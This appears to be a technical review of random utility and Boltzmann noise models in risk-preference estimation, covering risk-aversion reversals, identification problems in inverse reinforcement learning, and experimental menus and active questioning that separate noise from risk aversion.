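Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, agree that the standard logit model is flawed, but think its critics have demanded too much of its alternatives. Suppose gamble X pays $4, $9 or $12 with equal probability, while gamble Y, the safer one, pays $4 with probability one third and $10 otherwise. A moderately risk-averse person prefers Y. An extremely risk-averse person cares almost only about the worst outcome, which is $4 in both gambles, and so is nearly indifferent. If people choose more reliably when their preferences are stronger, the extremely risk-averse person should choose Y less often than the moderate one, and a model that predicts this would be correct.

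Keffert and Schweizer measure strength of preference by how much money would have to be added to the worse option to make it as good as the better one. They propose that a noise model should have to make the safer choice more probable as risk aversion rises only when this amount also rises. The amount always rises with risk aversion in choices between a sure sum and a gamble, and it does so in most of the choices that experimenters use.

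They also propose a model that applies the noise to this amount of money. With CARA utility, this is the same as comparing options by the sure sum the person likes as much as each one. The $10 is then better by $0.89 in the first row of the table and by $5.31 in the last. With a beta of 1 per dollar, the probability of the safe choice rises from 85 per cent at r = 0.1 to 99 per cent at r = 0.5.

With CRRA utility, comparing these equivalent sure sums is less reliable when both options are risky. One choice in the Danish experiment was between a gamble that paid 4,500 or 50 Danish kroner with equal probability and one that paid 2,500 or 1,000. In a model that compares their equivalent sure sums, the predicted probability of choosing the safer gamble starts to fall once the CRRA coefficient exceeds 1.67.

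Keffert and Schweizer then estimated risk aversion separately for each of the 253 Danish participants, using five models. Each model had two versions, one with the same noise parameters for everyone and one with separate parameters for each person. With shared noise, the standard logit model compressed everyone's estimated CRRA coefficient into the range from −1 to 1. For 164 people, this estimate differed by more than 0.2 from the one with individual noise. With individual noise, the standard logit model's estimates largely agreed with those of the other models, and no model clearly fitted best. They conclude that researchers should avoid combining the standard logit model with a single noise level for everyone.

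### Anne and Bob

Giving each person their own noise level does not solve the problem for choices outside the data. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (Sung and Wincelberg, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a researcher has estimated CRRA coefficients of 0.8 for Anne and 0.3 for Bob. The model uses normally distributed noise instead of the logit's. The variance is 0.5 for Anne and 1 for Bob, so Anne is more risk-averse and her choices are less noisy. The table gives the predicted probability that each takes the sure sum, first for the original amounts and then with every amount tripled.

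| Sure sum or gamble (equal chances) | Anne | Bob | Anne, tripled | Bob, tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8, or $4 or $12 | 60% | 57% | 62% | 65% |
| $10, or $4 or $16 | 65% | 62% | 69% | 74% |
| $14, or $6 or $22 | 64% | 63% | 68% | 77% |

Anne chooses the sure sum more often than Bob at the original stakes but less often at triple stakes, which Sung and Wincelberg call a reversal. Tripling the amounts multiplies a difference in CRRA utility by 3 to the power of 1 minus the risk-aversion coefficient, which is 3^0.2 ≈ 1.25 for Anne and 3^0.7 ≈ 2.16 for Bob. Their noise stays the same, so Bob's preference for the sure sum grows much more relative to the noise than Anne's does. If a researcher observed only the choices at triple stakes, the model would still rank Bob as less risk-averse than Anne, although he chooses the sure sum more often.

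Sung and Wincelberg let each person have a different smooth noise curve and still find reversals for any two people with different CARA or CRRA coefficients. To construct a reversal, they replace the risky option with a lottery that usually gives the safe option and occasionally gives the gamble. This shrinks both people's utility differences in the same proportion. When the differences are tiny, any smooth noise curve is almost a straight line, so only its slope matters. They then choose amounts for which Bob's utility difference is so much larger than Anne's that it outweighs any difference in slope between their noise curves.

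They prove the same when the amount of noise also depends on the options, as long as similar pairs of options have similar noise. Reversals are unavoidable exactly when the ratio

u″(Bob, x) / u″(Anne, x)

has no upper limit as the amount x varies. The second derivative u″ measures how sharply a utility function curves at x, and so how much the person minds a small risk there. For Anne and Bob, the ratio is 0.375 × √x, which grows without limit.

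The ratio does have a limit if the amounts are limited. Between $4 and $66, the range the table covers, it never exceeds about 3.05. If the standard deviation of Bob's noise were at least 3.05 times Anne's, there would be no reversals in that range. In the example, it is only 1.4 times Anne's. A researcher who knows the range of rewards in advance could therefore prevent reversals, but might have to assume noise levels that do not fit the choices.

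Sung and Wincelberg recommend utility functions for which the ratio has a limit. One option is a weighted average of two CARA functions, or of two CRRA functions, where the two functions are the same for everyone and only the weights differ. Another is a family in which the reciprocal of absolute risk aversion rises with money at the same rate for everyone. An example is a group of people whose utility is the square root of their total wealth but who start with different amounts of money. These functions make it possible to avoid reversals but do not rule them out, because a risk-averse person who makes many errors may still gamble more often than a less risk-averse person who makes few.

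Models in which people err with the same probability in every choice also avoid this problem, as long as the more risk-averse person errs less often. They violate the assumption that similar pairs of options have similar noise, because the error rate stays the same however close the options are, then jumps to one half when they are equally good.

Keffert and Schweizer would accept a fall in safe choices for pairs like X and Y, so Sung and Wincelberg's general theorem does not rebut their argument. But all three choices in the table are between a sure sum and a gamble, where Keffert and Schweizer also expect the more cautious person to choose the sure sum more often. Their Danish data does not settle the matter either, because models that predict the same choices at an experiment's stakes can still give absurd predictions at higher ones. Sung and Wincelberg also cite an experiment by David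 Bruner, in which more risk-averse people made fewer errors, as evidence that greater risk aversion does not lead real people to make fewer safe choices.

### Fitting beta and risk aversion together

The same problem arises if an IRL learner fits CRRA utility to the demonstrator's 75 safe choices. Suppose she has no other money and values an amount x at x^a, so that a smaller exponent a means more risk aversion. The model then gives the sure $100 odds of

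exp(beta · (100^a − 0.8 × 130^a)).

With beta fixed at 1, the modelled probability of the safe choice peaks at about 74 per cent, when the exponent a is near 0.64. Even if she had taken the $100 in all 100 trials, the best estimate of a would still be 0.64.

At a higher beta of 2.1, two quite different people fit the record, because the model predicts about 75 safe choices whether a is 0.8 or 0.3. A person with a = 0.8 would gamble for any prize above about $132, while one with a = 0.3 would hold out for about $210. If the learner had to decide for her whether to accept an 80 per cent chance of $170, it would gamble under the first fit and take the $100 under the second. An algorithm that searches for the best fit step by step may settle on either value of a, depending on where it starts.

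Apesteguia and Ballester warn of identification problems and biased estimates, and IRL is especially prone to both. Many applications use a fixed beta, where the ceiling matters most. Others pool many people's choices and give everyone the same beta, as in the version of the logit model that performed badly on the Danish data. Learners also often must act at stakes or in environments the demonstrations do not cover, and the Anne and Bob example shows that even a model with individual noise can go wrong in such cases.

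A designer can reduce these problems by expressing the strength of preference in the units of the reward, so that beta means the same at every level of risk aversion. Some risk-sensitive IRL models already do this. One of them values a gamble by the average of its worst outcomes. The 80 per cent chance of $130 is then worth $78 to someone who averages the worst half of outcomes and $52 to someone who averages the worst third. The sure sum is worth $100 to both, so at any given beta the more cautious person chooses the sure sum more often.

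## Observations that separate noise from risk aversion

To find out why the demonstrator took $100 over an 80 per cent chance of $130 in 75 of 100 trials, a researcher needs other choices, about which the explanations disagree. This works only for a limited list of models, because with no restriction on the planner any reward fits any behaviour. Four models of the demonstrator are on the list here, with the value of $100 set to 1:

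- Risk-neutral noise. She wants money and follows the Boltzmann model. The best fit to her record is beta = 0, so she tosses a coin.
- Curved utility, with a beta of 10 or 20. (A beta of 12.5 goes with the square root.)
- Probability weighting with γ = 0.61. Every dollar counts the same, and beta is 5.2, or 0.052 per dollar.
- Imprecise perception. She reads probabilities correctly but treats $130 as closer to $100 than it is, as in the simple model based on Khaw, Li and Woodford.

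### Asking the same question again

Sung and Wincelberg point out that if noise can vary freely from one pair of options to the next, models of this kind imply only that people choose the option they prefer at least half the time. A risk-neutral person prefers the gamble, so 75 safe choices in 100 are strong evidence against every model of this kind that assumes risk neutrality. The remaining alternatives to risk aversion are errors that favor the safe option, such as imprecise perception, reluctance to do arithmetic, or habit.

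The order of the choices can reveal a habit. If each choice is independent of the last, a demonstrator who picks one of two options 75% of the time should switch between them about 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 99 ≈ 37 times in 100 rounds. Only three or four switches would suggest that she tended to repeat her previous choice, and the record would contain far less information than 100 independent decisions.

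Repeating the choice also shows whether a group's 75 per cent rate of taking the sure sum holds for each member. If everyone takes it with a probability of 0.75 each time, on average only 62.5 per cent of people will give the same answer twice. If three quarters always take it and the rest never do, everyone will give the same answer twice. Two rounds with ten people could be enough to distinguish these cases, because in the first case the chance that all ten repeat their answer is below 1 per cent.

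A researcher can also ask the demonstrator to put a price on the gamble. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) derives how these prices should relate to choices if preferences are stable and noise is unbiased, even if one task is noisier than the other. Under those assumptions, someone who usually takes the $100 over the gamble should usually price the gamble below $100.

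This condition is a weak test for group data, because a group can fail it even when every member meets it. Suppose half of a group prefers the sure sum, choosing it 99 per cent of the time but ranking it higher in only 51 per cent of valuations. The other half prefers the gamble, choosing the sure sum 49 per cent of the time and ranking it higher in 1 per cent of valuations. The group as a whole then favours the sure sum in 74 per cent of choices but only 26 per cent of valuations.

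Economists had long taken such gaps between choices and valuations as evidence against stable preferences. O'Donoghue and colleagues re-examined 323 experiments from that literature and 424 from two newer datasets. People looked more cautious in choices than in valuations in about 70 to 80 per cent of them. But even under the strictest assumptions about noise and differences between people, the group shares were significantly inconsistent with stable preferences in only 20 per cent of the older experiments and 12 per cent of the newer ones.

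Linking each person's choices to her own valuations gave a much more powerful test. It rejected stable preferences in about 80 per cent of 84 groupings of the newer data, but it assumed that preferences and noise are normally distributed, and that assumption could be responsible for the rejections. Choices tended to look more cautious than valuations when people chose between a sure sum and a two-outcome gamble, and less cautious with three-outcome gambles. The demonstrator also chose between a sure sum and a two-outcome gamble, so some of her caution might disappear if a researcher asked her for prices instead.

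### Two more menus

When outcomes are certain, a demonstrator's attitude to risk cannot change which option is best. Lazzati and Metelli prove this for a demonstrator who maximises the expected utility of her total return. Each course of action leads to one known return, and every utility function that rises with the return ranks these returns in the same order. A demonstrator who takes a sure $100 over a sure $130 has therefore made a mistake or cares about something besides the money.

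Their demonstrator makes no errors, but in a Boltzmann model utility affects how reliably she picks the better option. Under the curved-utility fits to her record, beta times the difference in utility between $130 and $100 is beta/4 − 1.37, so the predicted share of choices for the $130 depends heavily on beta.

The other menu divides both chances of winning in the original choice by four, offering a 25 per cent chance of $100 or a 20 per cent chance of $130. As shown earlier, curved utility and probability weighting then favour different options, and beta does not change the prediction under curved utility.

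| Model | 25% of $100 over 20% of $130 | $130 over $100, both certain |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral noise | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Curved utility, beta = 10 | 56.8% | 75.5% |
| Curved utility, beta = 20 | 56.8% | 97.4% |
| Probability weighting | 43.7% | 82.7% |
| Imprecise perception | 75.3% | 83.6% |

The perception model still predicts about 75 per cent for the uncertain menu, because it uses only the ratio of the two probabilities, which is still 0.8.

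Suppose the researcher sets a cut-off between two of these predictions and wants to be wrong at most 5 per cent of the time, whichever is true. With the uncertain menu, she needs about 155 choices to tell curved utility from weighting and about 70 to tell curved utility from imprecise perception. She needs about 580 to tell pure noise from curved utility and about 680 to tell it from weighting.

The certain menu separates pure noise from the other models much faster. It takes about 8 choices to rule between noise and curved utility with a beta of 20, 20 choices for weighting, and 36 for curved utility with a beta of 10. The menu is poor at telling curved utility from weighting. With a beta of about 11.8, curved utility makes the same prediction as weighting, 82.7 per cent, so no number of choices from this menu would separate the two. The menu is more useful for measuring beta, which cannot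 be determined from the original record.

Someone who favours the noise explanation could object that comparing $130 with $100 is too easy a test, because people make more errors when a choice takes effort. The riskless mirror of the gamble, which pays 80 per cent of $130 for certain, answers this objection because it keeps the arithmetic. The square-root and weighting fits predict that the demonstrator will choose the $100 over the mirror about 44 or 45 per cent of the time. If she avoids arithmetic or underestimates the $130, she should still choose the $100 about 75 per cent of the time. About 25 choices would be enough to distinguish these two rates.

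### Changing the gap and the spread

Raising the prize above $130 widens the gap in expected value. Under risk-neutral noise with any beta above zero, the gamble becomes the more frequent choice once the prize exceeds $125. Under the square-root fit and the perception model, this switch happens at $156.25, and under weighting at about $165. If utility is a power of the amount, it happens at about $142 when beta is 20 and $173 when beta is 10. A switch above $125 is therefore good evidence against noise, but it does little to identify the source of the caution.

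Choices between options of very different value help to measure carelessness. All the models with a positive beta predict that the demonstrator will almost never choose a certain $100 over an 80 per cent chance of $1,000. If she does so in one round out of ten, she is probably picking at random in about a fifth of the rounds.

A more revealing test keeps the expected value at $104 and varies only the spread of the outcomes. The table shows the predicted share of choices that go to the sure $100.

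| Alternative to $100 | Risk-neutral noise | Square-root utility | Probability weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of $94 or $114 | 50% | 44% | 47% |
| 80% chance of $130 | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 40% chance of $260 | 50% | 99% | 55% |
| 5% chance of $2,080 | 50% | over 99% | under 1% |

Risk-neutral noise predicts the same share in every row, whatever beta is. With square-root utility, caution grows with the spread. With probability weighting, caution grows at first and then reverses, because a 5 per cent chance gets a weight of about 0.13, which makes the last gamble worth about $274. A few choices from the last row would distinguish utility curvature from probability weighting better than 100 choices between the 25 and 20 per cent chances.

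### Turning the errors round

When an error favours the safe option, a researcher can try to make it favour the risky option instead, as the opposed Danish price lists did for carelessness. The error should then make the demonstrator look bolder, while real risk aversion should still make her look cautious.

For a single choice, the simplest precaution is to swap the positions of the two options on the screen. If the demonstrator is risk averse, she will still choose the sure sum. If she chose it only because she habitually presses the left-hand button, she will switch to the gamble.

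Arithmetic is harder to reverse, but both options can be made equally complicated. The mirror of an 80 per cent chance of $125 pays $100 for certain. If the alternative is an 80 per cent chance of $130, a risk-averse demonstrator who does the sum should still take the certain $100 about 75 per cent of the time. Someone who took the certain amount only to avoid arithmetic would no longer have a reason to take it. The perception model also predicts a change, to about 44 per cent, because both amounts now have the same 80 per cent attached and $130 still looks slightly larger than $125. About 25 choices would separate the predictions of 75 and 44 per cent.

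### Varying what she has already won

Suppose the demonstrator has no other money and her utility is the square root of her total money. If she already has about $110, she is indifferent between the sure $100 and the gamble. A researcher who gave her $200 before each choice should see her take the sure sum about 49 per cent of the time instead of 75 per cent. About 35 choices would be enough to detect this difference.

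Risk-neutral noise and probability weighting with linear utility predict no change in her share of safe choices. The perception model does too if she attends only to the amounts on offer. Under constant absolute risk aversion, she would still prefer the sure sum, but the money in hand shrinks every difference in utility. With a fixed beta, her share of safe choices would therefore fall from 75 per cent towards 50, but not below it. A change would be good evidence that she cares about her total winnings, but finding no change would not be evidence of noise.

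The questionnaire that Lazzati and Metelli used for their five-move game allows a stricter test than counting the people who changed their answers, because it also records the pattern of the changes. For the second-lowest level and the fourth move, participants answered at nine amounts of winnings, from €0 to €400. Someone who becomes bolder as she gets richer should switch from a cautious action to a risky one at most once and never switch back. Someone picking between two actions at random would produce such a pattern only about 2 per cent of the time.

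### What one environment leaves open

Lazzati and Metelli also show why a single environment is not enough, even when the researcher knows the reward and the demonstrator never errs. Suppose she prefers an equal chance of $0, $25, $75 or $100 to an even chance of $25 or $75. (Their examples use returns between 0 and 1, scaled up here to dollars.) If the utility of $0 is zero, this choice implies only that

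U(100) ≥ U(25) + U(75).

A function that gives the four amounts utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 199 satisfies this condition, and so does one that gives them 0, 1, 99 and 199. If the second option is changed to a 30 per cent chance of $100, its expected utility is 59.7 under both functions. The first option has an expected utility of 50.5 under the first function and 74.75 under the second, so the changed option is better under the first function and worse under the second. A researcher could not have told from the original data which function was right.

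The ambiguity can harm the demonstrator if a learner acts on her behalf. In another of their examples, she takes a sure $50 over a 9 per cent chance of $100. Under one function that fits this choice, the two options are equally good, but under another, the gamble is worth less than a tenth as much as the sure $50. A learner that inferred the first function could take the gamble for her, and if the second were correct, she would give up more than nine-tenths of the value she could have had.

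The proof that observing her in every possible environment would remove the ambiguity uses the standard gamble, a method from decision analysis. It offers the demonstrator a sure return or a gamble between a higher and a lower one, and varies the chance q of the higher return until both options are optimal for her. At that point,

U(sure) = q · U(higher) + (1 − q) · U(lower).

If a gamble between nothing and the highest possible return H were available, one such question would give the utility of any return in between. In their construction it is not, because both outcomes of the gamble share the reward of the first step. They therefore link three questions, for returns of 1.5, 1 and 0.5:

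- U(1.5) = q₁H + (1 − q₁)U(1)
- U(1) = q₂U(1.5) + (1 − q₂)U(0.5)
- U(0.5) = q₃U(1)

These equations determine U(1), and further standard gambles then give the utility of every other return.

The method depends on finding the demonstrator's exact point of indifference, which is easy only if she makes no errors. If her choices are noisy, she is indifferent where she takes each option half the time. The square-root fit puts that point at an 88 per cent chance of $130. Distinguishing that chance from one 5 percentage points higher would take nearly 90 choices and would measure only one point on the utility curve.

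### Choosing informative questions

Choices are hard to collect, so it helps to select the questions well. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) studies a learner that designs each question using the answers so far. The learner starts with a finite list of candidates, each combining a score for how bad every outcome is with a rule for giving bad outcomes extra weight. The paper proves that for any two different candidates, some question has no answer that is best under both. The same holds for long sequences of decisions, where the learner must also infer how much the person discounts the future.

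The theorem requires at least three outcomes with different costs. With only two, a demonstrator with any of the candidate risk attitudes picks the option with the lower chance of the worse outcome. A choice between an 80 and a 70 per cent chance of $130 therefore reveals nothing about risk attitude. It can still help detect errors, because none of these risk attitudes would explain why a demonstrator often takes the 70 per cent chance.

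The learner scores each candidate by regret, which is how much worse the person's answer is than the best available one by that candidate's standards. Its confidence in a candidate is proportional to exp(−k × total regret), where k sets how quickly it learns. A question separates two candidates well if each candidate's best answer would have high regret by the other's standards, so the learner looks for a question that makes the product of these two regrets large.

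By this measure, the choice between $100 and a 5 per cent chance of $2,080 separates square-root utility from probability weighting more than 1,000 times as strongly as the choice between the 25 and 20 per cent chances. In the second choice, either person would lose little by giving the other's answer.

Cheng and colleagues tested the approach on simulated people with 36 candidates. They prove that random questions eventually identify the right candidate, but in the simulation this took up to 5,000 rounds. Designed questions were much faster. Speed matters for their main application, automated financial advisers, because clients will not answer hundreds of questions. Raising k speeds up learning but makes the learner more likely to settle on the wrong candidate.

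However, all the candidates are risk attitudes, and the simulated people always answer optimally. When the true attitude was missing from the list, the learner that used designed questions settled on the closest candidate. Such a learner could therefore assign a definite risk attitude to a person who is merely careless.

Adding a coin-tosser, someone who is indifferent between all options, to the list would not help. She has no regret whatever she chooses, so the learner would never lose confidence in that candidate. Cheng and colleagues outline a Bayesian alternative that divides the score of the chosen option by the total for all the options, as the Boltzmann formula does. A coin-tosser then gives each of two answers a probability of one half, so a consistent series of answers is evidence against that candidate.

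*Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) applies a similar idea to the worst-case model of Singh and colleagues. In that model, each demonstration can narrow the set of probability distributions that the demonstrator guards against. Many demonstrations leave the set unchanged, so the robot predicts which distributions the next one could rule out and favours situations that would test unexplored parts of the set. In six simulated problems, with 30 runs of each, this method learned faster than choosing situations at random, and its results varied less between runs.

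The evidence from people is weaker. A participant in a driving simulator followed a car that, every four seconds, kept its speed, accelerated or braked. Chen and colleagues checked that, over one continuous drive, their method would have favoured the manoeuvres that turned out to be informative. They did not compare the two methods on separate drives, because people tend to change their driving style from one drive to the next. The check is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much time the method would save with a real driver.

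### Wrong beliefs, hidden costs and overfitting

The driving study also shows a problem that better questions alone do not solve. Its most informative moment came when a participant kept up a high speed while the gap to the leader closed rapidly. Chen and colleagues class this driver as risk-seeking, but they also say he kept his speed because he thought the leader was unlikely to brake. Since the participants did not know the probabilities, a risk-seeking driver would look the same as one who was optimistic about the leader. Active selection could make this worse, because changing how often the leader brakes may change the driver's beliefs while the robot is measuring them. The method assumes that those beliefs stay fixed.

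A researcher who can run extra choices can separate false beliefs from decision weights by offering a bet on the opposite event. Suppose the demonstrator treats an 80 per cent chance of winning as 61 per cent. If she believes the chance is 61 per cent, she must also believe that the chance of losing is 39 per cent, because the two have to add up to 100. A ticket that pays $100 if the original gamble loses is then worth $39 to her, so she should prefer it to a sure $30. If she instead knows the odds but weights them with γ = 0.61, her weights don't have to add up to 1. The ticket's true chance of 20 per cent gets a weight of only 0.26, so she should prefer the $30.

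A motive that the model leaves out can also look like risk aversion. The demonstrator may dislike waiting for the draw, or think that gambling is wrong. With a beta of 0.052 per dollar, a motive that lowered the value of every gamble by about $25 would explain her 75 safe choices. Unlike risk aversion, it would have the same effect however far apart the outcomes were. It would also cancel out when both options are gambles, so she should choose about evenly between the 25 per cent chance of $100 and the 20 per cent chance of $130. If she dislikes the wait, the researcher can remove its effect by delaying the sure payment by the same amount.

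Longer tasks may have many such costs, and finding them one at a time is impractical. Rawat and Rust cite a result that a researcher can recover the reward exactly if she knows one policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. Its zero expected reward gives her a reference point for everything else, but she has to learn it from something other than the choices.

A model with enough parameters can fit many of these patterns after the fact, so it should also predict choices that were not used to fit it. The researcher should hold out a whole menu rather than a random 25 of the demonstrator's 100 choices, because every model that fits the other 75 would predict about the same share of safe choices in those 25. For example, she could fit the models to the original choice and the two sure amounts, then test them on the 5 per cent chance of $2,080. If square-root utility and weighting both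 fit the first two menus, they will still make opposite predictions about the third.

Some demonstrations cannot provide such a test. In Lazzati and Metelli's game, two of the 15 participants followed strategies that lost at most 1 per cent of the best attainable expected utility under each of four utility functions: a straight line, a square root, a square and the participant's own curve from single gambles. Since all four fit their play almost perfectly, it reveals almost nothing about their attitude to risk. To check whether the square root merely happens to suit this small game, Lazzati and Metelli would need to fit each person's utility in one game and use it to predict that person's moves in another, where the best action depends on the utility function.
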